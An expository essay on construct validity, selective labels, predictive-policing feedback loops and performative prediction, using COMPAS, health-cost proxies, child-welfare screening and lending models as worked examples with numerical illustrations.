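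Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Jacobs and Wallach attribute these disparities to an arrest label that reflects racist policing, and argue that a tool with such a label can only make that policing worse.

The label is a serious concern, but the error rates alone do not prove that the label caused them. ProPublica also used new arrests to decide which scores were wrong, so a defendant who was scored high-risk and committed a crime without getting caught would count as an error by the tool. Whether COMPAS makes decisions worse also depends on what judges would have decided without it.

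### Why more data does not help

An invented example isolates the effect of the label. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom commit one offense. The police arrest half of the offenders in group A, a quarter of those in group B, and no innocent people. The files therefore contain 100 arrests for group A and 50 for group B.

A model given only a person's group will learn to give members of group A a score of 0.10 and members of group B a score of 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated to the label. They also appear to identify offenders better than chance, although they don't.

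| What the scores are checked against | Rate in group A | Rate in group B | AUC of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 10% | 5% | 0.59 |
| Offending | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

The share of people with a label of 1 is the share who offend multiplied by the share of offenders whom the police arrest. For group A, that is 20% × 50% = 10%. But 10% × 100% and 40% × 25% also equal 10%, and the arrest files do not show which pair of rates is correct.

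More data would only make the estimate of the product more precise. With 1,000 people, the margin of error around group A's 10% is about 1.9 percentage points. With a million it would be about 0.06 points, but the estimate would still be centered on 10%, not 20%. More features would not solve the problem either. A person's address might help the model predict where the police make arrests, which would raise its AUC against the label without making it better at identifying offenders.

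Analysts need information from outside the files to estimate true offending rates. If a reliable survey showed that the police catch half of the offenders in group A and a quarter in group B, analysts could divide group A's recorded rate of 10% by 0.5 and group B's recorded rate of 5% by 0.25, and get 20% for both groups. If they wrongly assumed that the police catch half of the offenders in both groups, they would estimate offending in group B at 10%, which is half the true rate.

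An incomplete label does less damage when it misses the same share of cases in each group. If the police caught half of the offenders in each group, both would have an arrest rate of 10%. The model would underestimate offending by half, but it would no longer rank one group above the other.

Real arrest records miss some types of crime more often than others, because the police hear of most robberies but only a minority of rapes and sexual assaults. Even if the police arrested the right person for every such crime they learned of, the records would still omit the crimes they never heard about.

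Reporting rates are calculated per offense, while a recidivism label is assigned per person. If each offense independently has a 25% chance of leading to arrest, someone who offends four times has a 68% chance of being labeled 1, compared with 25% for someone who offends once. Arrests are therefore likely to identify frequent offenders more reliably than occasional ones, which makes the label somewhat more accurate than the reporting rates suggest.

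Figures on reporting do not show which offenders escape arrest, but *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites a large body of work that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes whose prevalence differs little by race. The invented example has the right structure for those crimes, whatever the exact numbers are. It may be less accurate for crimes in which victims can usually identify the offender. The COMPAS label combines misdemeanors and felonies, so arrest is probably a reasonable proxy for some of the crimes it covers and a poor one for others.

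### Using cost to measure need

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, describe the general problem with a causal diagram. They write Y\* for the target, which decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and Y for the label that a model predicts in its place. A measurement model links the two. It is a set of assumptions, often left unstated by developers, about how the recorded outcome depends on the real one.

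Some American health systems use a model to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help. The developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used the cost of care to represent need. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an analysis of one such model. According to Jacobs and Wallach, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients were Black and how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, taking Black and white patients with similar predicted costs and comparing their health, which the model had not used. The Black patients were sicker. Because they had less access to care, the health system had spent less on them than on white patients with similar needs.

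Better predictions would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One receives all of it, but the other can get only 60%, so their costs are $10,000 and $6,000. If the program admits everyone with predicted costs above $8,000, it will admit the first patient and exclude the second even if its predictions are perfect. The second patient would be admitted only if they needed more than $13,333 of care.

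Cost can also be misleading after patients join the program. Guerdan and colleagues note that enrollment can increase a patient's medical costs while improving her health. An analyst who judged the program by its effect on costs could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

This problem is easier to fix than the one with arrests. Doctors already record many signs of illness, so developers can choose a label closer to health and check the predictions against it. These records are imperfect too, because patients with less access to care are less likely to be diagnosed. But Obermeyer and colleagues were able to use them to discover a mistake that they could not have found from the cost data alone.

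### When the label is the agency's own decision

Child-welfare agencies use predictive models to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. One of these, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, scores each child's risk of removal from home. Its label is the agency's own later decision to place the child in foster care. The agency hopes to identify children in danger, but the model is trained to predict which children the agency will remove.

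Suppose two offices each receive reports about 1,000 children, 50 of whom are in serious danger. The first office removes 100 children, including 40 of those in danger. The second removes 40, including 30 of those in danger. A model trained on these decisions would estimate the average risk at 10% in the first office and 4% in the second, although 5% of the children are in serious danger in both.

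A label of 1 also means something different at each office. Of the children removed by the first office, 40% were in serious danger, compared with 75% of those removed by the second. Another ten years of decisions from both offices would not correct this if their habits stayed the same.

Coston and colleagues recount that Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the Allegheny score against emergency visits and hospital stays for injuries, which the agency does not decide. Children with higher removal scores at the time of a report were also more likely to have such a visit or stay later. Vaithianathan's team concluded that foster placement was a reasonable proxy for harm to children.

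This is good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, because hospitals record injuries for their own reasons. But injuries are only part of what child-welfare workers worry about, and severe neglect might never bring a child to a hospital. The check could also miss differences between offices. If the model in the invented example ranked children correctly within each office, its scores could be associated with injuries overall, even though the average score for the same level of danger was two and a half times as high in the first office as in the second.

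### Whether there is anything to be valid against

On Ásta's account, a baseball umpire tries to judge the path of the ball, but his call determines whether the pitch is a strike. If an institution's labels always worked like strike calls, they could never be wrong, and there would be no point in asking about construct validity.

Realists can reply that the fact a label measures must be independent of the people who record it, but not of every institution. Burglary depends on property law, but whether a man broke into a house last March does not depend on whether the police arrested him. An arrest can therefore be a good or bad measure of burglary. By contrast, apart from clerical errors, a foster placement cannot be a mistaken measure of whether the agency removed a child, though it can be a mistaken measure of something else, such as danger to the child.

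This reply seems right about past acts, but it is less convincing for constructs such as risk. People may have no general disposition to reoffend. They might commit crimes only in particular circumstances, such as when they lose a job or meet an old friend. If so, under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a score called "risk of recidivism" would not measure any attribute of the defendant, even if it predicted arrests well. The accurate name for it would be a forecast of arrests.

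A more pragmatic approach, close to Messick's later view, is to ask how the score will be used. A county that wants to know how many people its jail will book next month needs a forecast of arrests, so an arrest label is the right one. A judge who wants to protect the public needs to know about crimes, including those that don't lead to arrests. The same score can therefore be valid for the county's purpose but doubtful for the judge's.

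This advice is useful because it does not require anyone to settle whether a general disposition to offend exists. But it still depends on facts. There is reason to doubt the judge's use of the score because some people commit crimes for which the police never arrest them. If usefulness were the only standard, an institution could validate a score just by being satisfied with it. Messick also required evidence for what the scores mean.

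Jacobs and Wallach suggest that people may also disagree about how to understand the construct itself, not only about how to measure it. They regard disagreements about how to understand it as disputes about values, and argue that mathematics can hide this from the people the decisions affect.

Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. Northpointe answered ProPublica by arguing that Black and white defendants rated high-risk had the same probability of recidivism. Researchers then showed that a tool like COMPAS cannot both meet this standard and have equal error rates for the two groups if the groups' recidivism rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between the standards means choosing which values to uphold.

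That description is fair, but the label itself can create the conflict. In the example, the two groups offended at the same rate, and only their arrest rates differed. Anyone who tested a tool against arrests would have to choose between equal error rates and equally meaningful scores, even though the groups' offending rates did not require that choice. It is worth checking the label before concluding that a dispute is entirely about values.

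Jacobs and Wallach seem too optimistic in considering most of their other constructs, apparently including risk of recidivism, relatively uncontested. One judge may want to know who will injure somebody, while another wants to know who will break any law. A new arrest for shoplifting confirms a high score for the second judge but not for the first. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar case, in which one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test works and the first that it doesn't.

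"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) concluded that anyone who proposes a test has to state the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. For a recidivism tool, this would mean saying which crimes matter, over what period, and why. Once a court has decided that it cares about violence, how many violent crimes are missing from arrest records is a question of fact, not values.

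Child welfare is harder, because the agency has to decide both how much danger a child is in and how much danger justifies removing a child from its parents. Two social workers might agree that a child has a 5% chance of serious injury and still disagree about removal. Hospital records could show the true figure was closer to 2% or 10%, which might change either worker's mind. But if both accept the new figure and still disagree, whether the label is 1 or 0 depends only on which of them made the decision.

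## How the institution's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded

When a child-welfare agency removes a child from home, nobody finds out what would have happened if the child had stayed. Similarly, a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to, and a court sees new crimes in the community only from people it released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the term "selective labels" for data like these, in which the institution's earlier decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome.

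The gap in lending records differs from the one in crime records. A survey might uncover an unreported burglary because the burglary still happened, but a refused applicant has no repayment history to uncover because there was no loan. Better record-keeping cannot show whether she would have repaid one.

### A model that learns from approved applicants

Suppose a loan officer receives 2,000 applications, half from people with steady jobs and half from people with irregular incomes. She approves everyone with a steady job. She asks the others about their savings, approves the 200 with large savings and refuses the remaining 800. The lender's files include each applicant's type of income but not their savings. Of the people she refused, 30% would have defaulted.

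| Type of income | Applicants | Approved | Default rate among the approved | Default rate if all had loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 8% |
| Irregular | 1,000 | 200 | 5% | 25% |

A model trained on these files gives steady earners a score of 0.08 and irregular earners 0.05. On the approved borrowers it is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.53, slightly better than chance. If the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone, the lender will expect 50 defaults from irregular earners and get 250. Across all 2,000 applicants the AUC is 0.35, much worse than chance, because the model ranks the safer group as riskier.

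The lender could not have discovered this by testing the model on more approved borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on real lending models, which found that such tests misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Other institutions also use information that the model doesn't have. Guerdan and colleagues mention social workers who consider what callers tell them on the phone.

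*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the 39,579 it had accepted in the usual way. Refusals cannot explain the whole difference. Monedo had refused 18,047 other applicants, and even if all of them would have fallen behind, the rate for everyone who went through the usual process would have been only 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when the loans were made.

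Retraining on newer loans can make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have a feature with the value −1, and the rest have +1. The formula can only multiply this feature by a weight of zero or more, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, it would set the weight to zero and treat the groups alike. But if it starts with any positive weight and sees only the outcomes of the loans it makes, it approves only the +1 group, sees them all repay, and raises the weight as far as it can. It ends up confident that the other nine tenths of applicants would default. A more flexible formula could avoid this mistake, but the lender would still have no data on the people it refused.

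### Repairs and what they assume

Lenders can try to infer what refused applicants would have done, a practice called reject inference. In the example, assigning the model's 5% default rate to the 800 refused applicants leaves the estimate for all irregular earners at 5%. Labeling all 800 as defaulters raises it to 81%. A compromise called parceling multiplies the model's estimate for refused applicants by a factor the lender chooses. A factor of three gives 13% for all irregular earners. Getting the correct 25% requires a factor of six, which the lender can't determine from its records.

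Using the model's own estimate is reasonable only if the files contain everything that influenced both approval and repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that staff may overrule a good score because of a court judgment against the applicant, which the model may not include. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the files omit nothing relevant. A common correction gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants, but this doesn't help if the lender has never approved anyone like them. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, which assumes that the experts are right when they agree.

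Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using a range instead of a single guess. If the lender is sure that between 10% and 50% of the refused would default, the default rate for all irregular earners is between 9% and 41%. The lender then trains its model against the worst case in that range. If the range contains the true rate, each retrained model stays within a calculable distance of the model the lender would have if it knew all the outcomes. Refusing fewer people or narrowing the range reduces that distance.

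In Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, reject inference improved scoring only modestly. They gained more by changing how they tested models. They kept refused applicants in the test data, drew outcomes for them at random using probabilities from earlier scores, and averaged the results over many draws. Their results suggest that using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept would raise profits by about 8%. The method still depends on the earlier scores being roughly right about applicants who were refused loans.

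Lending to a random sample of refused applicants requires less guesswork. If the lender approves 100 of the 800 by lottery, about 30 will default, and it can estimate the refused group's default rate to within about 9 percentage points. The selection must be truly random, and the loans and economic conditions must resemble those that later applicants will face. The lender also loses money on the defaults. A court could hardly use a lottery to release defendants it considers dangerous.

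Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which provides another source of random variation. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 additional releases account for the 60 additional reoffenders, a reoffending rate of 30%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this idea, using differences between decision-makers as evidence about people whom some of them would have refused.

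Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to compare judges with a model, a method they call contraction. In the example, the model would pick the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 releases, and the analyst would count them as detained. If 90 of the remaining 700 had reoffended, compared with 120 of the 700 people the strict judge released, the model would have chosen better.

Both calculations are valid only if the two judges receive comparable defendants. The 30% estimate also requires that judges affect reoffending only by releasing or detaining people, and not, for example, by imposing different conditions on those they release. The court cannot observe how the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have behaved. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new evaluation methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues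 demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

### Patrols that supply their own data

A police department's choice of where to patrol also affects which crimes it records, because officers can discover crimes only where they go. Place-based predictive policing uses past records to forecast where and when crimes will occur, so the department can send patrols there. If officers then record more of what happens in those places, the forecasts influence the next round of training data.

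PredPol, one of the largest vendors of this software, published an algorithm adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. Its predicted crime rate for a place at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the place's background rate and tᵢ is the time of each earlier recorded crime. Each of those crimes raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. The formula uses only recorded crimes, so an unrecorded offense has no effect on the prediction.

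*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes a test of a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighborhoods in two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as those elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people for policing at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

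That disparity came entirely from the existing records, because the simulated patrols had not yet discovered anything. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and included the additional crimes in later training data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

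Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that the feedback does not depend on the estimates of drug use, and that even records that began as a fair sample of crime would become unrepresentative. That seems right, but the result does depend on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. The Markup (2021) noted that their study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent studies were rare because vendors had not released their raw data.

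### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the feedback with a simpler model. Balls in an urn represent the crimes recorded so far, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. Nobody records any crime in the other area that day.

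Suppose the areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each color. If the first recorded crime is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, so the next recorded crime has a 2/3 chance of being in A. If it is, the chance for the third rises to 3/4. The first three recorded crimes therefore have a 1/2 chance of all coming from the same area, compared with 1/4 if the officer chose areas by tossing a coin. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

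A longer initial record makes the result more predictable, but not more accurate. Ensign and colleagues took starting counts of 609 and 379 from the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. If those areas had equal crime rates, the first area's share of patrols would still settle near 62%. The share would not keep growing toward 100%, but the model would never correct the imbalance in the old records.

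When the rates differ, the model exaggerates the difference. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the model eventually sends all of them there.

The process may take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 balls, A's count has to grow about a thousandfold before B has twice as many as A, which would take nearly 8,000 years at one visit a day. Larger differences in crime rates speed up the process, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol did. In one set of simulations, the two Oakland areas had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. Over 1,000 days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 57% of them.

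Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback, because they can enter the records without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents in both areas report crime at the true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. That is still too high, but much closer to the correct share of 57%.

One proposed correction is to discard a larger share of the discovered crimes from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and discovers a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records then contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves nine for each area. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, although the predictions remained noisy. But it assumes that the officer discovers crime at the true rate in both areas. If she searches people more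 aggressively in A, A will still look worse in the remaining records.

### A field trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a randomized trial of the PredPol method, which Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps of 20 small target areas. Each day's map came at random from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

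The ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, and no division had a significant rise in total arrests on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas were much higher on those days, with 208 in one division compared with 102 on the other days. But the algorithm's target areas in that division also had about twice as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime were almost the same. In another division, arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

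This is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not make arrests more unequal in those divisions. It doesn't show that either kind of map was unbiased, because both may have directed patrols toward the same groups. The trial also didn't test the feedback that worried Lum and Isaac, which can arise when a department trains a model on the arrests its patrols produce. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, most of which come from victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse for a system based on arrests or on crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue.

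### More crime or more records

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, distinguish two ways that using a prediction can affect its outcome. If a teacher expects a student to do well and gives her harder exercises, the student may learn more. King and Mertens call this substantive sensitivity, because the thing predicted changes. If the teacher only grades the student's essays more generously, they call it interpretive sensitivity, because only the measurement changes. A multiple-choice test with a fixed key leaves little room for interpretive sensitivity, but the student can still learn more from the harder exercises.

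Similarly, interpretive sensitivity can affect a bank's opinion that a borrower is unlikely to pay, but it affects a count of days overdue much less. If a higher interest rate made the borrower miss payments, that would be substantive sensitivity.

In policing, a rise in recorded crime can fit either kind. Suppose police record 40 crimes a month in an area, and the number rises to 60 after a forecast leads them to send more patrols.

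| Possible explanation | Actual offenses | Share recorded | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the additional patrols | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Officers notice more of the same crime | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Crime rises, perhaps because patrols provoke confrontations | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Patrols deter some crime but record much more of the rest | 80 | 75% | 60 |

In every case the forecast of more recorded crime comes true, even if actual crime has fallen. The department's records contain only the last column, so the department would need outside evidence to tell the explanations apart, as with the arrest files earlier.

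The Los Angeles trial provides some evidence that patrols deter crime. At average patrol levels, reported crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter burglars but also lead to more drug arrests, the forecast for the area will fall if the model is trained on burglary reports and rise if it is trained on arrests.

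## Modelling a prediction that changes its own target

When forecasts decide where the police patrol, next year's crime records depend partly on this year's forecasts. Similarly, when a lender's scores set its interest rates, its later records of who defaults depend partly on those scores. Economists began to study such predictions mathematically in the 1950s. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded an area of machine learning on the subject, drops the usual assumption that a model has no effect on its own data.

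### A separate set of data for every model

A lending model is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as the weight on income. θ (theta) stands for all of these numbers, so choosing a model means choosing θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), gives the model's penalty, such as squared error, on a case z, which consists of a person's features and label. A model's risk is its average loss over the cases it is applied to.

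In the standard theory, those cases follow one distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and labels that would result from using each possible model. If a formula charges people more for having changed jobs recently, its D(θ) may contain more defaults by those people than the D(θ) of a formula that leaves out job changes.

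The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that result from its own use:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here E means the average. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases that test them.

A model is performatively stable if, on the data it induces, no other model has a lower average loss. A lender that retrains a stable model on the resulting loans gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data it induces. If predictions do not affect the data, stable and optimal models are both those with the lowest average loss.

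Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the institution can collect data under its current model, train a new one and see whether the new one does better on those data. To check optimality, the institution would need to know how people would react to models it has never used.

### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the outcome has a chance of 1/2 + θx, but the true chance is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is how strongly the feature is connected to the outcome when predictions have no influence, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome.

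Suppose the outcome is default, x is +1 for people with irregular incomes and −1 for people with steady ones, and the two groups are the same size. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25. These values give default rates higher than a real lender could sustain, but they keep the arithmetic simple. If the lender gives everyone a score of 0.5, θ is 0 and 70% of irregular earners default. A model trained on these loans has a θ of 0.2 and gives irregular earners a score of 0.7. Once the lender charges them based on that score, 75% default. Retraining raises θ to 0.25, and their default rate rises to 76.25%.

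The process settles at a stable point, θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The model is then perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 76.7% of irregular earners will default and 76.7% do.

In this example, a deployed model's average squared error is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. The optimal model gives irregular earners a score of 0.9, although only 80% of them default. Splitting the error into two parts explains how an exaggerated score can minimize it. The first part is p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of default. Even someone who knew p would have this much error, because individual outcomes would remain uncertain. The second part is the squared gap between the score and p.

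| Model | θ | Score for irregular earners | Their default rate | Error from uncertainty | Error from the gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 0.500 | 70.0% | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| Trained on those loans | 0.2 | 0.700 | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.1900 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0 | 0.1789 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.900 | 80.0% | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.1700 |

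The errors for steady earners are the same, since their scores and default rates mirror those of irregular earners. With 1,000 people in each group, the stable model leads to 767 defaults by irregular earners and 233 by steady earners, while the optimal model leads to 800 and 200. The total is the same, but the optimal model adds 33 defaults to the group that was already worse off. The lender's error is lower because each group's default rate is closer to 0% or 100%. Minimizing error can therefore favor a model that pushes default rates toward the extremes.

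Research on paying forecasters for accuracy has reached similar conclusions. Under a "proper" scoring rule, such as the common one based on squared error, experts do best by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this property generally fails if the report can influence the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that such rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the incentive is toward more extreme outcomes, because they are more predictable.

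The same formula covers self-defeating predictions if ε is negative. Suppose x = +1 now marks students at high risk of dropping out, high scores bring them help, and ε is −0.25. The stable model predicts that 66% of them will drop out, and 66% do. The optimal model predicts 63.3%, and 66.7% drop out. Because it understates the risk, the students get slightly less help, and their outcomes become slightly easier to predict.

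Ordinary training would not lead the lender to the exaggerated model (θ = 0.4), even though it is optimal. On loans made under the stable model, its error is 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, so an analyst testing it on past data would reject it. Its error falls to 0.170 only after borrowers react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting current conditions "learning" and changing the conditions "steering". Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error by 0.018 through learning and lowers it by 0.027 through steering.

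A lender could still choose the exaggerated scores without intending to harm anyone. It would do so if it tried different formulas in different branches and kept the one with the lowest error on its own branch's loans.

### Why retraining usually settles down

Many institutions deal with changing data by regularly retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a stable model if predictions do not affect the data too strongly. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how strongly convex the loss function is, and β bounds how quickly the loss function's gradient changes.

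The sensitivity, ε, is an upper limit on how far the data move per unit change in θ. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share of cases moved times how far they move. If raising θ by 0.1 turns 2.5% of all cases from repayment (0) into default (1) and changes nothing else, the data have moved by 0.025, or 0.25 per unit of θ.

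The other two numbers, γ and β, describe the loss function. Plotted against θ, the loss forms a valley, and γ is the valley's minimum curvature. A large γ means the valley has steep sides and a clearly defined bottom. β limits how quickly the valley's slope can change as the data or the model changes.

The proof compares the effects of an institution using either of two models that are one unit apart. The resulting data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the loss differs by at most εβ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its minimum, which is the retrained model, moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is less than 1, the two retrained models are closer together than the original two. Repeated retraining then brings any starting model toward the same stable one, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

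In the coin example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.25, each round of retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance, and four rounds remove more than 99% of it. If εβ/γ were 0.9, removing 99% could take 44 rounds. A lender that waits a year to see who defaults could then need 44 years, and its borrowers would change in many other ways over that time.

Retraining may never settle if any of the conditions fails. In another of the paper's examples, a single score θ applies to everyone, and the outcome is 0 if the score is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. This could describe a school that tutors all its students when their predicted dropout risk is at least 50%, if tutoring always prevents dropout. When the model predicts 1, the school tutors everyone, nobody drops out, and the retrained model predicts 0. The school then stops tutoring, everyone drops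 out, and the next model predicts 1 again. The optimal score is 1/2, even though no student drops out at that score.

Institutions often use cutoffs like this one, but that does not mean retraining will usually fail. If applicants' scores are spread widely, a small change in the formula moves only a few people across the cutoff, and the data change gradually. Retraining is more likely to fail if many people score close to the cutoff.

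Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in a simulation built on real credit data. In the simulation, applicants alter their features to get better scores, but whether each person defaults stays fixed. The experiment therefore supports the theory about retraining but does not test it when scores cause defaults, as in the paper's opening example, where a high interest rate leads to a default.

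### A stable model can be the worst one

A theorem in the 2020 paper shows that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. For the coin, if θ can range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.13.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the limit can be too loose to be reassuring. In their example, every data point z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Suppose θ ranges from −1 to 1, γ and β are 1, ε is 0.75, and every loss has 1 added to keep it positive.

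An institution that starts with θ = 1 has a loss of 0.75, the lowest it can achieve. Its data points are all at 0.75. On these data, a model with θ = 0.75 would have a loss of 0.72, so the institution switches. The data points then move to 0.56, and the loss rises to 0.86. Each further round of retraining also lowers the loss on the current data but raises it once the data move. The process converges on θ = 0, which is the only stable model and has a loss of 1, the highest of any available model. The theorem guarantees that retraining converges here because ε is below γ/β.

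Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber because it receives only data consistent with it. Their example is a strong reason not to treat the end of retraining as a sign of success. But its loss function rewards the model for pulling the data along with it, much as a seller profits from shaping demand, and does not measure forecasting error. In the coin example, where the loss does measure forecasting error, the stable model's error is only about 5% higher than the optimal model's, and irregular earners are better off with the stable model. Still, good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecast is useful, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stable predictions that match average outcomes exactly but explain none of the variation between people.

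Miller and his coauthors propose estimating the distribution map first and then calculating the best model from it. The coin lender could use θ = 0.2 for one year and θ = 0.3 for another. It would see default rates of 75% and 77.5% among irregular earners, work out that ε is 0.25, and calculate an optimal θ of 0.4. This takes far fewer trials than searching blindly, but if the lender only wants to reduce error, it will also arrive at the exaggerated scores sooner.

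### When only the outcome reacts

A distribution map can describe almost any reaction to a prediction, which makes the map hard to learn. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case, in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the features the model used. A high score may make a borrower default, but it cannot change how long she had held her job when she applied. The coin example also fits this case. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the example of a predicted insolvency, as Merton did.

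In this setting, a function p\*(x, ŷ) gives the chance of the outcome for someone with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. This function contains everything the institution needs to know about how people react to predictions, and the institution can consider each person separately.

Kim and Perdomo's main example is the early warning systems that American schools use to find students who may not graduate. If a warning brings effective help, the student graduates and the warning looks like a mistake. Suppose a school provides a tutor to anyone whose predicted chance of graduating is below 40%, and one student has a 50% chance without a tutor and a 70% chance with one. A score of 0.5 is accurate, because she gets no tutor, and its average squared error is 0.25. A score of 0.3 would get her a tutor but would be inaccurate, with an average squared error of 0.37. A school that chose between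 these scores to minimize squared error would therefore give her the 0.5, even though the 0.3 would give her a better chance of graduating and is the score the school would choose to minimize the number of students who fail to graduate.

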